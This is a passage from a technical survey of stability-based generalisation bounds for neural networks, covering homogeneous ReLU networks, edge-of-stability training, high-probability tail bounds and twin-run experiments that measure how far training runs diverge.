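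In experiments on three public classification datasets, Richards and Rabbat found that a larger c led to longer first-layer weights. They trained both layers of sigmoid networks with full-batch descent, but tried c only up to 0.65 because larger values required more steps. The result agrees with the theory that longer weights must offset weaker scaling of the output.

### Work from 2026

Kernel methods no longer always need wider networks than stability arguments do. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists an earlier kernel result for full-batch descent on shallow smooth networks. For targets that the kernel can represent with a finite norm, a width of order d⁵√n gives an excess risk of order 1/√n, where d is the input dimension. This width is below n^(3/2) once n exceeds d⁵. The paper's new theorems cover SGD and more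 than one hidden layer, again with fixed output weights.

Lei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks*, removed the need for a smooth activation. On data separable with margin γ, they obtained a test loss of order 1/(nγ²), up to logarithmic factors, with a width polynomial in ln n. They also fixed the output weights and used full-batch descent. Since ReLU has no usable second derivative at its corner, they replaced the stability argument with a bound that holds uniformly over networks close to the starting weights.

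## Deep networks and ReLU activations

The bounds for networks with one hidden layer assume that the output weights are fixed. When training changes several layers, the weights of each layer multiply those of the others, and no finite L or β holds over the whole parameter space. Stability analyses of deep networks must therefore limit the weights or compare the runs by something other than their parameters.

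### A product of two weights

Take again the model that multiplies its input by a and then by b. For the input 1, the target 1 and squared error, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², and its gradient has length

|ab − 1| · √(a² + b²).

Wherever ab = 1, the loss is zero and its largest curvature is a² + b². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) define the same function, but the largest curvature is 2 at the first and about 100 at the second, so the step-size limit 2/β would be 1 near the first and about 0.02 near the second.

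A loss with a bounded slope has the same problem. With the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−ab)), the gradient at a = 0 and b = 1,000 has length 500, and the curvature is 250,000. Depth makes the constants more sensitive to the size of the weights. If the model is a product of ten weights, all equal to r, the gradient of its output has length √10 · r⁹, which is 0.006 for r = 0.5, 3.2 for r = 1 and 122 for r = 1.5.

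### Homogeneity and the direction of the weights

A ReLU unit satisfies max(0, cu) = c · max(0, u) for every c > 0. In a ReLU network with H layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the weights by c therefore multiplies the output by c^H:

Φ(cw; x) = c^H Φ(w; x).

Such a network is H-homogeneous, so multiplying all its weights by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^H, its gradient by c^(H−1) and, away from corners, its curvature by c^(H−2). In a three-layer network, doubling every weight multiplies these by 8, 4 and 2. The sign of the output, and hence the predicted class, depends only on the direction v = w/‖w‖. All directions lie on the unit sphere, where L can be finite.

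Ma, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, used this to allow larger steps than the 1/t schedule of Hardt and colleagues. Their loss is max(0, −yΦ(w; x)), which is zero for a correct prediction and otherwise equals the size of the wrong output. It is H-homogeneous too, so a gradient step on example z can be written as

w − η∇f(w; z) = ‖w‖ · (v − η‖w‖^(H−2) ∇f(v; z)).

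A step of size η on the weights acts on their direction like a step of size η̃ = η‖w‖^(H−2), followed by a rescaling to length 1. If the weights shrink during training and H exceeds 2, η can be much larger than η̃.

The weights do shrink under this loss, because homogeneity implies ⟨w, ∇f(w)⟩ = Hf(w). Each step therefore changes their squared length by the factor

1 − 2Hη̃f(v; z) + η̃²‖∇f(v; z)‖².

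Let s be the lowest population risk on the unit sphere, and suppose the training loss at v never falls below s/2. With η̃ = 2c/(Hst) for a constant c ≥ 1, the squared length then falls at least as fast as 1/t, apart from adjustments at the start. The actual step size η = η̃/‖w‖^(H−2) is on average at least of order

t^((H−4)/2).

For H = 3 this is 1/√t. After 10,000 steps, weights that started at length 1 have length about 0.01, and η is 100 times η̃. For H = 4 the steps can stay constant, and for larger H they can grow. The proof fixes η̃ in advance, so η must depend on the current length of the weights and differs between runs.

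### Approximate smoothness and the resulting bound

ReLU networks have corners on the sphere as well. Ma and colleagues assume that for every example there is a β-smooth function f̄ whose gradient is close to that of the loss at every point of the sphere:

‖∇f(v; z) − ∇f̄(v; z)‖ ≤ κ.

At κ = 0, this is ordinary smoothness on the sphere. Let δ_t now be the distance between the directions of two runs. A step on a shared example gives, before rescaling,

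δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 + η̃β)δ_t + 2η̃κ,

and the rescaling can stretch the distance by a further factor of about 1 + 4cM/(st), where M is the largest loss on the sphere. The replaced example adds 2η̃L with probability 1/n. The burn-in argument then bounds the expected generalisation gap, measured at v, by

(1 + 1/q) · (LA)^(1/(q+1)) · T^(q/(q+1))/n,

where q = (4c/s)(M + β/H) and A = (8c/(Hs))(L + κn). The corner error κ carries a factor of n because it can arise at almost every step, whereas the replaced example comes up only once in n steps on average.

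For a fixed κ > 0, the bound is of order (T/n)^(q/(q+1)), which no longer shrinks with n after a full pass. If κ is at most of order 1/n, T can grow almost as fast as n^(1+1/q). Since M is at least s, q is at least 4. Ignoring constants, this allows at most about n^(1/4) passes, or 15 for 50,000 examples.

The constants make the bound large. If H = 3, M = 1, s = 1/2, β = 6, c = 1 and L = 3 (the smallest value that homogeneity allows for this M), then for 50,000 examples and κ = 0 the bound is 0.79 after one pass and 7.2 after ten. Both are vacuous because the training loss stays above 0.25, so the gap cannot exceed 0.75. Raising κ to 0.01 increases the bound after one pass to 0.97.

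Ma and colleagues also prove a version without a Lipschitz constant, using a form of on-average model stability. This version requires κ = 0 and allows somewhat longer runs when β is large compared with s.

### Which of these assumptions real training meets

Networks with ReLU units and convolutions are homogeneous if they have no bias terms. The other conditions are harder to meet. The gradient of f̄ is continuous, so κ must be at least half the largest jump in the gradient of f. The loss max(0, −yΦ) also has a corner at Φ = 0, where the gradient jumps by the length of ∇Φ. For a given network, κ is therefore fixed and does not shrink with more data. Squaring both the loss and the activations removes the corners, but the result is no longer an ordinary ReLU network.

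The condition s > 0 is a more serious difficulty, because it fails for every network with more than one layer. The sphere then contains directions in which all the weights in one layer are zero, so the output is zero for every input, and so is this loss. This makes s zero however noisy the labels are, although Ma and colleagues argue that label noise generally ensures s > 0. The stability proof does not need s if the training loss along the run stays above some positive level, which then replaces s/2.

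Even this weaker condition fails in long runs for one of the paper's proposed architectures. To obtain H = 3 in a deeper network, Ma and colleagues divide the weights of the earlier layers by their length, so that only the last three layers affect the scale of the output. The gradient for a normalised layer is perpendicular to its weights, so a gradient step never shortens them. The total length of the weights therefore cannot keep falling as 1/√t. As the other layers shrink, v approaches a direction in which those layers and the loss are zero.

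Training in practice also differs from this setting in its loss. Large networks often fit every training example, including mislabelled ones, but the lower limit on training loss rules this out. They usually minimise cross-entropy, which still has a gradient on correctly classified examples and tends to increase the norm of the weights once the network separates the classes. For H > 2, a larger norm makes η̃ larger for a given η.

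The experiments compare step-size schedules but do not test the bound. A ResNet-18 network trained on CIFAR-10 images learned faster and reached better accuracy with steps proportional to 1/√t than with 1/t. In a three-layer ReLU network, steps proportional to 1/(t‖w‖) gave about the same training accuracy as 1/√t, and both did better than 1/t. This supports the view that a good fit is still possible with a 1/t schedule for the direction.

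### Deep smooth networks near their starting weights

Taheri, Thrampoulidis and Mazumdar (2025), in *Sharper Guarantees for Learning Neural Network Classifiers with Gradient Methods*, extended the argument for wide shallow networks to J hidden layers. They train every layer by full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss, with smooth activations and Gaussian starting weights. Let w* be a network with a small training loss, and D its distance from the starting point w_0. If the width m is at least of order

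(6D)^(6J+4),

with a constant that depends on J, the run stays within order D of w_0. In that region the negative curvature is small enough for the stability argument to work. The expected generalisation gap is then at most

(2.2η(G + 1/4)²/n) · E Σ R_S(w_t) ≤ 9D²(G + 1/4)²/n,

where G is the largest gradient of the network's output at the start.

Width does not appear in this bound. The starting point enters through D and G, so the bound is smaller for a network whose weights need to move less to fit the data. Depth enters through G, which can grow exponentially with J for Gaussian starting weights. The required width also grows quickly with depth. For D = 2 and two hidden layers, it exceeds 10¹⁷ units per layer, even if the J-dependent constant in the width condition is 1.

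If the network's gradients at initialisation separate the data with margin γ, D is of order (ln n)/γ. Training for about n steps then gives a test loss of order e^(O(J))/(γ²n), up to logarithmic factors, with a width polynomial in ln n. With noisy labels, training for √n steps gives an excess risk of order 1/√n, but the width must be of order n^(3J+3), which is about 10⁴² units for 50,000 examples and two hidden layers.

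Earlier bounds for deep networks mostly used Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a class can fit random signs. Under the same margin condition, Zixiang Chen and colleagues obtained a bound of order 4^J√(m/n)/γ² for ReLU networks of moderate width. With m = 500 units per layer and n = 50,000 examples, √(m/n) is 0.1, compared with 0.00002 for 1/n. Both approaches give bounds with a factor that grows exponentially with depth. Some Rademacher bounds also depend on the distance from the starting weights, but in a norm that can be up to √m times larger. Others use the total length of the weights, which grows with width even if training hardly moves them.

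Taheri and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 250 to 600 units on MNIST and FashionMNIST, and compared the sum of training losses in their bound with the measured generalisation gap. The two curves were close and the computed values were not vacuous. However, the researchers could not check the width condition, and they used a single run in place of the average over datasets. They also used softplus, which violates the theorem's requirement that σ(0) = 0.

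Other optimisers need a different measure of the distance between runs. The Gauss–Newton method multiplies each gradient by the inverse of a matrix built from the network's output gradients, so it takes shorter steps in directions to which the outputs are sensitive. Replacing a training example therefore changes the matrix as well as the gradient. In *Non-Asymptotic Optimization and Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gauss–Newton in Overparameterized Models*, Cayci (2025) measured the distance between runs using the average of their two matrices and showed that shared steps are nearly non-expansive in wide networks. Adding a damping constant λ to the matrix improves stability but slows the fit. For a fixed λ, the worst-case bound after one pass is still of order 1/λ in an infinitely wide network, so it does not shrink as n grows. In a later version, *Non-Asymptotic Generalization and Optimization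 Bounds for Stochastic Gauss-Newton in Deep Neural Networks*, Cayci (2026) found that the stability bound improves with smaller batches and a larger smallest eigenvalue of the matrix.

### Minimum-norm ReLU networks

El Harzli, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient Conditions for Stability of Minimum-Norm Interpolating Deep ReLU Networks*, compare the outputs of two trained networks instead of their parameters. They assume that training returns the network with the smallest weights among those that fit the training data exactly, and do not analyse SGD itself.

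Their main theorem has two conditions. Some layer k must have a weight matrix close to rank one, so that it passes on little more than a single number computed from the layers before it. That number must also be stable, changing by at most ε at a fresh input, with high probability, when one training example changes. If some network whose layers have norms of at most B fits the data, and the matrix has exactly rank one, the output of an H-layer network then changes by at most

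(1 + 8B^(2H−k+1))ε.

The proof uses homogeneity, which implies that the layers after a rank-one layer can only multiply the number they receive by one constant if it is positive and by another if it is negative. The training labels fix these constants. The number cannot be very close to zero at a training example, because the later layers would then need large weights to produce an output of 1 or −1. The constants therefore change little when the number changes.

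The factor in front of ε can be large. For H = 8, k = 7 and B = 2, it is 8,193.

Stability can fail without the low-rank layer. For example, suppose a three-layer network with two units in each hidden layer is trained on the input (1/2, 0) with label 1 and the input (0, 1/10) with label −1. In a minimum-norm solution, each input coordinate has its own path through the network, and the output at (u, 0) is 2u. If the first example is replaced with (1/4, 0), also labelled 1, the output at (u, 0) becomes 4u, so the output at the old training point (1/2, 0) rises from 1 to 2. The whole network is therefore unstable, even though the part the theorem would apply to, the leading direction of the middle layer, follows only the second coordinate and does not change.

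The predicted class stays correct in this example, and the construction does not extend directly to more data. A ReLU network without biases that outputs 1 at (1/2, 0) must output 1/2 at (1/4, 0), so it cannot fit both points if both have label 1.

El Harzli and colleagues do not establish when the early layers are stable. They trained eight-layer networks with weight decay on two-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and found that the later layers were close to rank one. The early layers and the full network became more stable at similar rates as n grew. They compared networks trained on entirely separate sets of images, which is a much larger change than replacing one example.

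### Training at the edge of stability

Taheri and colleagues' proof requires a step size η small enough that the training loss falls at every step. In full-batch gradient descent on neural networks, however, the largest curvature of the training loss often rises to about 2/η and hovers there, while the loss oscillates from step to step but falls over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues described this regime in 2021 and called it the edge of stability. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) gives an example of a three-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.5, where the largest curvature of the loss levels off near 4.

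In the model with two weights, the step size affects where training can end. With η = 0.5, gradient descent can settle at a perfect fit only if a² + b² is at most 4, as it is at (1, 1). Near (10, 0.1), each step multiplies a small error by about −49, so the weights move away from that fit. In larger networks, oscillations grow when the curvature passes the stability threshold, and the third-order terms of the loss then push the parameters towards flatter regions.

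This behaviour conflicts with the condition η ≤ 2/β. The constant β must bound the curvature of every example's loss at every point the runs might visit, so it is at least the measured curvature of the average loss. At the edge of stability, the condition holds at best with equality, and it fails whenever the curvature rises above 2/η. A smaller step size may not help, because the curvature can rise to the higher threshold. The general non-convex argument gives no useful bound either, because its growth factor 1 + ηβ is at least 3 per step when β ≥ 2/η.

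The runs may separate more slowly than that. In a direction with curvature 2.1/η, the distance between two nearby full-batch runs would grow by 10% per step, or about 14,000-fold over 100 steps if the curvature stayed constant. A stability bound for this regime would have to account for how long the curvature stays above the 2/η threshold and in which directions the runs differ.

*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) recounts Andreyev and Beneventano's finding that, under SGD, the average curvature of a batch's own loss along that batch's gradient settles at 2/η. The curvature of the full training loss stays lower. Measuring the full-batch curvature can therefore be misleading, because it can satisfy the 2/η limit while many individual steps do not.

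Some recent work explains why training can succeed in this regime. *Product-Stability* (2026) proves convergence of gradient descent at the edge of stability, and *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent* (2026) studies convergence rates for large steps. Both concern optimisation and do not bound the generalisation gap. Taheri and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer and quadratic activations can learn the XOR problem in d dimensions with a step size equal to its width. Training takes about log d steps and, up to logarithmic factors, a number of examples proportional to d, whereas the kernel-based guarantees need about d². Each step uses fresh data, and the proof tracks the weights directly instead of comparing neighbouring datasets.

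In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) proposed a generalisation bound that applies even when training runs move apart. With a constant step size, SGD may keep moving within a bounded set, called an attractor, instead of settling at one point. They bound the largest generalisation gap on the attractor in terms of its "sharpness dimension", which depends on how strongly a training step stretches or shrinks distances in each direction.

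Tuci and colleagues build their measure on the Lyapunov dimension, which comes from the theory of chaotic systems. Suppose the logarithms of the stretch factors in three directions are 0.1, −0.05 and −0.2. The first two add up to 0.05, so expansion outweighs contraction across those two directions. Adding all of the third would make the total negative, and adding a quarter of it brings the total to zero. The Lyapunov dimension counts the first two directions plus that quarter, which gives 2.25. Similarly, a network with millions of parameters can have a low-dimensional attractor even though nearby runs separate along some directions. Tuci and colleagues report that experiments on fully connected networks and transformers, including GPT-2, support their theory.

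The largest curvature alone does not determine how well a model generalises. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) make identical predictions on every input, although their curvature differs fiftyfold. *Large Learning Rates Impair Length Generalization* (2026) cites a large comparison by Jiang and colleagues in which curvature-based measures correlated most strongly with generalisation, but notes that this does not establish causation.

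## Guarantees for a single training run

A bound on the expected gap averages over many possible training sets, but a practitioner has only one. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, so that no two coincide. A learner stores its training set and counts the examples above 1/2. If the count is even, its model has a loss of 0 on every stored example, and if it is odd, a loss of 1. On all other inputs the loss is 1/2. The gap is therefore +1/2 on half of all training sets and −1/2 on the other half. The average gap is zero, even though the training error is off by 1/2 on every training set.

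Markov's inequality applies only to quantities that are never negative. The generalisation gap can be negative, so the inequality cannot be used to show that a small average gap makes large gaps rare, as Feldman and Vondrák (2018) point out in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*.

Uniform stability does exclude this learner, because replacing one example can turn an even count odd and so change a loss from 0 to 1. Below, γ is the uniform stability, M is the largest possible loss, and p is the probability that a guarantee fails.

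### McDiarmid's inequality

Suppose a function G of n independent examples changes by at most c when any one of them changes. McDiarmid's inequality then gives

P(G − E G ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2t²/(nc²)).

Bousquet and Elisseeff applied it to the generalisation gap. Replacing one example has three effects:

- The population risk changes by at most γ.
- The losses on the n − 1 shared examples change the training error by at most γ.
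- The replaced example's own term changes the training error by at most M/n.

So c is 2γ + M/n. Setting the right-hand side to p and adding the expected gap, which is at most γ, gives

R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) ≤ γ + (2γ√n + M/√n) · √(ln(1/p)/2)

with probability at least 1 − p. The original theorem has 2γ and 4γ in place of γ and 2γ, because it defines stability by removal.

With 50,000 examples, M = 1 and p = 0.05, the bound is 0.016 for γ = 1/n. For γ = 1/√n, which is typical of SGD on smooth convex losses with steps of order 1/√n, the bound is 2.5. This is vacuous, and more data does not help because γ√n stays at 1.

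### Removing the factor of √n

In a 2018 paper, Feldman and Vondrák reduced the stability term from γ√n to √(γM), ignoring the dependence on p. The proof considers hypothetical runs of the algorithm on many independent datasets. A method from differential privacy selects a run with nearly the largest gap, and the selection is stable when one example changes. The argument for expected gaps therefore applies to the selected run. This bounds the expected largest gap among many runs, and hence how often a single run can have a large gap.

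They also showed that for M = 1 the mean squared gap is at most 16γ² + 2/n, which suggested that the tail should depend on γ rather than on its square root. A year later, Feldman and Vondrák (2019) proved such a bound, up to logarithmic factors, in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*. Its stability term is of order γ ln n · ln(n/p).

Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) then gave a shorter proof of a better bound in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*. With probability at least 1 − p, the gap is at most of order

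γ ln n · ln(1/p) + M√(ln(1/p)/n).

The second term is the ordinary sampling error, which is present even for a model chosen before seeing the data.

Their proof splits the gap into one contribution per example. The contribution of z_i, called g_i, is defined using a model trained with a fresh example in place of z_i. It is that model's population risk minus its loss on z_i, averaged over the fresh example. The average of the g_i differs from the true gap by at most 2γ. Since z_i is a test example for this model, g_i averages to zero over z_i, whatever the other examples are. Replacing any other example changes g_i by at most 2γ. The expected product of two different contributions is therefore at most 4γ², so they are almost uncorrelated. The proof based on McDiarmid's inequality does not use this low correlation, and would give the same bound if all n contributions rose and fell together.

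To use the weak correlation, the authors group the examples into blocks of 1, 2, 4 and so on, up to n. They average each g_i over the other examples in its block, and then double the block size. Consider the change in g_i when the block size goes from m to 2m:

1. The doubling averages over m more examples. By McDiarmid's inequality, g_i changes by an amount of order γ√m.
2. With the examples outside a block of size m held fixed, the m changes within it are independent and average to zero. Their sum is therefore of order √m · γ√m = γm.
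3. There are n/m blocks, so all the changes together are at most of order γn.

The factor ln n comes from the number of doublings, each of which contributes the same amount; 50,000 examples need 16. Each proof step that uses concentration contributes a factor of √ln(1/p), and two such steps give ln(1/p). After the last doubling, each remaining term depends only on its own example, and these independent terms produce the sampling error.

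### Whether the logarithms are necessary

Bousquet and colleagues asked whether the factor ln n could be removed, since it does not appear in the mean squared gap. Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen removed it in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (August 2026). They draw a second dataset and toss a coin for each position to decide which dataset's example to use. Once both datasets are fixed, only the n coin tosses are random, and the proof can bound the whole sum at once instead of one block size at a time.

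This table compares the bounds for 50,000 examples, γ = 1/√n, M = 1 and p = 0.05, with all constant factors dropped. Each total includes a sampling error of 0.0077.

| Source | Stability term | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Bousquet and Elisseeff | γ√(n ln(1/p)) | 1.7 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2018 | √(γ ln(1/p)) | 0.12 |
| Feldman and Vondrák, 2019 | γ ln n · ln(n/p) | 0.68 |
| Bousquet and colleagues | γ ln n · ln(1/p) | 0.15 |
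| Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen | γ ln(1/p) | 0.021 |

The 2018 bound shrinks only like n^(−1/4), although it looks better than the two later bounds. At five million examples it is 0.037, while the bound of Bousquet and colleagues is 0.021.

With the published constants, the 2018 tail bound is 1.7 at 50,000 examples and the logarithm-free bound is 2.0, so both are vacuous. The bound on the mean squared gap is more useful here because, combined with Chebyshev's inequality, it limits the gap to 0.085 with 95% probability. At this level of stability, the logarithm-free bound is smaller than the Chebyshev bound only for failure probabilities below about 1 in 80,000.

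The remaining terms cannot be improved in general. In *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, Liu and Lu (2020) constructed stable algorithms whose gap is of order γ + M/√n with constant probability, but they left open whether the gap could grow with ln(1/p). Dewasurendra (2026) showed in *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* that it can, using a learner whose inputs contain a very large number of random signs. The learner gives a sign no weight unless its total over the training set is unusually high, and it increases the weight gradually past that threshold so that one example changes the loss by at most γ. Occasionally a sign's total crosses the threshold by chance, and the model then does better on the training set than on new data. In a single such problem, the gap reaches the order of the upper bound with probability at least p, for every p down to about e^(−cn), where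 c is a small constant.

The construction needs a number of signs that grows exponentially with n, and its learner is not SGD. SGD may well have a smaller tail, but proving this would require more than uniform stability and a bounded loss.

### Losses and gradients in Hilbert space

In *Algorithmic Stability I* (November 2026), Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen extended their result from numbers to vectors in a Hilbert space, which has an inner product and may have infinitely many dimensions. The theorem therefore covers gradients as well as losses, and its constants do not depend on the number of parameters.

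For losses, the gap is at most of order

γ ln(1/p) + √(V ln(1/p)/n) + M ln(1/p)/n,

where V is the variance of the trained model's loss on a fresh example. Earlier bounds on the gap had M² in place of V, so they gained nothing once γ fell below M/√n, as Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2021) noted in *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)*. For losses between 0 and 1, V is at most the population risk. If the population risk and γ are both of order 1/n, the whole bound is of order 1/n. At γ = 1/√n, however, the stability term dominates and a small variance helps little.

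Examples can also have different sensitivities. If replacing example j changes the loss by at most γ_j, the theorem uses the root mean square of the γ_j instead of the largest. When one example in a hundred has a γ_j ten times that of the others, the root mean square is only about 1.4 times the others' value, compared with ten times for the largest.

Gradients matter because training on a non-convex loss may stop where the training gradient is small without reaching a minimum, and the population gradient there could still be large. If gradient norms are at most L, the distance ‖∇R(A(S)) − ∇R_S(A(S))‖ satisfies the same bound as above, with L in place of M. Here γ limits the change in the gradient at any test point, and V is the variance of the gradient across fresh examples. If the loss is β-smooth, γ is at most β times the distance between the parameters, so a bound on that distance also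 bounds γ.

In 2024, Fan and Lei proved a gradient bound with an extra factor of ln n and asked whether that factor was necessary. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues replaced L² in the sampling term with the mean squared length of the gradient. The new result removes the ln n factor and replaces the mean squared length with the variance, which is smaller when the gradients of different examples point in similar directions.

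The paper also improves bounds on excess risk. For μ-strongly convex, L-Lipschitz losses, the minimiser of the training error has an expected excess risk of order L²/(μn). Excess risk is never negative, so by Markov's inequality it is of order L²/(μnp) with probability 1 − p. Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy replaced the factor 1/p with ln n · ln(1/p), and the November paper reduces it to ln(1/p). For p = 0.001 and n = 50,000, these factors are 1,000, 75 and 6.9. After T steps, projected subgradient descent has the same guarantee plus an optimisation term of order L²/(μ√T), so T must be about n² for the bound to keep its 1/n rate.

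### The randomness of SGD

The bounds above are stated for a trained model that is a fixed function of the dataset. SGD also depends on a random seed, which determines the order of the examples, and its uniform stability is defined using the loss averaged over seeds. Individual runs can therefore have large gaps even when uniform stability is small. Suppose the learner from the start of this section tosses a coin instead of counting examples, so that its loss on the stored examples is 0 for heads and 1 for tails. Its expected loss is then 1/2 at every point, whatever the dataset, so its uniform stability is 0, but every run has a gap of +1/2 or −1/2.

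Applying the theorems to the loss averaged over seeds bounds only the average generalisation gap over seeds. A guarantee for a single run requires a bound on the distance between the parameters that SGD learns from neighbouring datasets with that run's seed. SGD is deterministic once the seed is fixed, so the theorems apply if this distance is small for every pair of neighbouring datasets.

On smooth convex losses, shuffled SGD meets this condition for every seed, because the distance after K passes is at most 2ηLK. When SGD samples with replacement, the distance is at most 2ηL times the number of times the replaced example is drawn. In ten passes over 50,000 examples, the probability that any example is drawn 30 times or more is about 1%. For about 99% of seeds, the distance therefore stays below 60ηL, which is three times the bound on the average distance.

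Bassily and colleagues used their high-probability bounds on parameter distance in this way for losses with corners. If the distance exceeds ρ with probability at most p_0, and the parameter set has radius B, they bound the gap by a constant times

Lρ ln n · ln(n/p) + LB√(ln(1/p)/n)

with probability at least 1 − p − p_0 over both the dataset and the seed. They relied on the 2019 bound of Feldman and Vondrák. In the earlier privacy example with n² steps, ρ was 0.027. For L = B = 1 and p = 0.05, without constants, the first term is then 4.0, which is vacuous. The logarithm-free bound lowers it to 0.08.

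Non-convex losses are harder because fixing the seed removes the burn-in period, but the root-mean-square version of the November theorem still gives a result. In the earlier case of ten passes with L = 1, β = 10 and steps of 0.1/t, now with shuffling, replacing the example at position t in the first pass changes the loss by at most about min(1, 100,000/t²). The largest of these sensitivities is 1, but their root mean square is about 0.09. Ignoring constants, the stability term is 0.28 at p = 0.05, compared with the earlier bound of 0.013 on the expected gap.

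Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen also give a condition that does not require every seed to be stable. It limits the average over seeds of the squared change in the loss or gradient, with both runs using the same seed. The same theorem applies because the outputs for all seeds together form one vector in a Hilbert space. With high probability over the dataset, the theorem bounds the root-mean-square gap over seeds. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 1% of seeds can then have a gap more than ten times this bound. The coin-tossing learner fails the condition because replacing a stored example changes the loss on that example by 1/2 for every seed.

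## Measured stability of trained networks

For non-convex losses and a constant step size, the theory gives no useful general limit on how far apart two networks move during training when their training sets differ in one example. Researchers can measure this distance by training the network twice, once on each training set. The measured distances grow far more slowly than the worst-case bounds, but a guarantee derived from these measurements has much of the same looseness as those bounds.

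### Twin runs in 2016

Hardt and colleagues set one random training example aside and used the rest as their first dataset. For the second dataset, they put that example in place of a randomly chosen one. They then trained the same network on both datasets with the same seed. Every 100 updates they recorded the distance between the two sets of weights, layer by layer, and after every pass they recorded the training and test errors. They used four networks, all small by current standards:

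- On MNIST, a LeNet-style network with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer.
- On CIFAR-10, a network with three convolutional layers and a test error just below 20%. It used constant step sizes and no weight decay, dropout or altered images.
- On ImageNet, the AlexNet network, which did not perform reasonably without such aids.
- On the Penn Treebank, a text collection with 929,000 training words, a two-layer LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with 200 units per layer.

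The distance between the two runs grew more slowly than the number of steps T, even where the non-convex theory allows exponential growth. The bound for smooth convex losses grows linearly in T. The slower growth does not prove that training pulls the runs together, because the distance also grows in proportion to √T when two runs separate in random directions.

Halving the step size roughly halved the generalisation gap, most clearly on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, the step size affected the gap much more than the number of parameters did, which is consistent with bounds that depend on step size but not on parameter count.

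For AlexNet, the researchers also moved the replaced example to the start or the end of every pass. The weights diverged considerably more when the example came at the start. The burn-in argument for non-convex losses relies on this effect.

### What the link between distance and gap can establish

In these experiments, the distance and the gap often rose together, but both grow with training time and step size, so they would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. A stronger test would fix the training time and step size and compare networks that differ in stability for some other reason. A single pair of runs also gives only one sample of a quantity that the theory averages over examples and seeds.

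The average change in loss at the replaced example exactly equals the expected generalisation gap, so the expected gap is a lower bound on uniform stability. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier, cited in Hardt and Recht's textbook, that has a gap of about 0.14. If that gap is typical of the training procedure, the procedure's uniform stability for the 0–1 loss is at least about 0.14, and a sharper proof could not give a lower value.

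In *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, Katende (2026) trained pairs of linear models with 512 parameters on 256 examples, using full-batch gradient descent with different step sizes. At each step, he used the growth factor and the new separation to update a bound on the distance between the paired models. Raising the step size from 0.05 to 0.4 increased this bound eightfold, from 0.0056 to 0.0448, but the test error stayed at 0.0604.

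Stability and test error were almost unrelated in this experiment, but it is weak evidence about trained models. The models had apparently learned very little, since the label noise alone had a variance of 0.0625 and shuffling the labels made no material difference to the test error. Their training error was about 0.065, so they were also far from the exact fit that the paper's theory covers.

### Sensitivity to tiny changes in the weights

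Two training runs can end far apart even if the replaced example matters little. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of ResNet-20 networks on the same CIFAR-10 data in the same order, but slightly changed the weights of one network in each pair. Changing a single weight at the start of training was enough to send the two networks to different low-loss regions.

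They detected this by measuring the loss barrier, which is how far the training loss on the straight line between the two final weight vectors rises above a linear interpolation of the losses at its ends. A convex loss has no barrier. Reordering the hidden units to align the two networks did not reduce the barrier, so the networks probably differed in more than the order of their units.

The same small changes had much less effect 0.5% of the way through training, and halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initial weight scale produced a barrier. In a schedule of 200 passes, the first 0.5% is the first pass, when shuffled SGD first uses the replaced example. The position of that example in the first pass could therefore matter a great deal, as it did for AlexNet.

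The distance did not grow exponentially in this experiment either, and it followed almost the same curve for every size of initial change. The distance between two runs that have separated is therefore weak evidence of what separated them. A rounding error early in training might have the same effect as a replaced example. Graphics processors can produce such errors when they add numbers in a varying order. Kwok and colleagues mention hardware randomness as a source of noise in ordinary training, but removed it from their runs and did not measure its effect separately.

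Longer warm-up, larger batches and a wide, shallow architecture made training more stable. The benefit of width agrees with the theory for networks with one hidden layer. Weight decay made training less stable, whereas in the convex theory it brings runs closer together. Combining the wide architecture with a longer warm-up improved stability further but did not remove the barriers.

Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable than randomly initialised ones. But more pretraining did not always help. In two language tasks, the BERT checkpoint with the most pretraining had the largest barriers. In the fine-tuned language models, parameter distance had little or no correlation with barrier size, so it may be a poor proxy for a change in their behaviour.

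### How seeds hide the effect of one example

Uniform stability compares losses averaged over seeds, while the distance between twin runs compares networks trained with the same seed. If training is very sensitive to small changes, the twin networks can end far apart even though the two datasets produce nearly the same distribution of networks. The procedure then has poor argument stability but may have good uniform stability.

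Measuring the difference in average loss can take tens of thousands of training runs. Suppose the loss on one test image has a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds, and replacing a training example changes its average by 0.001. To estimate the change with a standard error of 0.0005, a researcher would need 80,000 independent runs on each dataset. If runs with the same seed had losses with a correlation of 0.99, 800 pairs would be enough. But early divergence between paired runs lowers that correlation, so sharing seeds reduces the number of runs by less.

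This problem is familiar in data attribution, where researchers try to predict how a model would change without particular training examples. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy". They also found that removing one example in a small regression problem moved the average prediction only modestly but made the predictions vary far more between seeds. For squared error, the expected loss includes this variance, so uniform stability would reflect the change.

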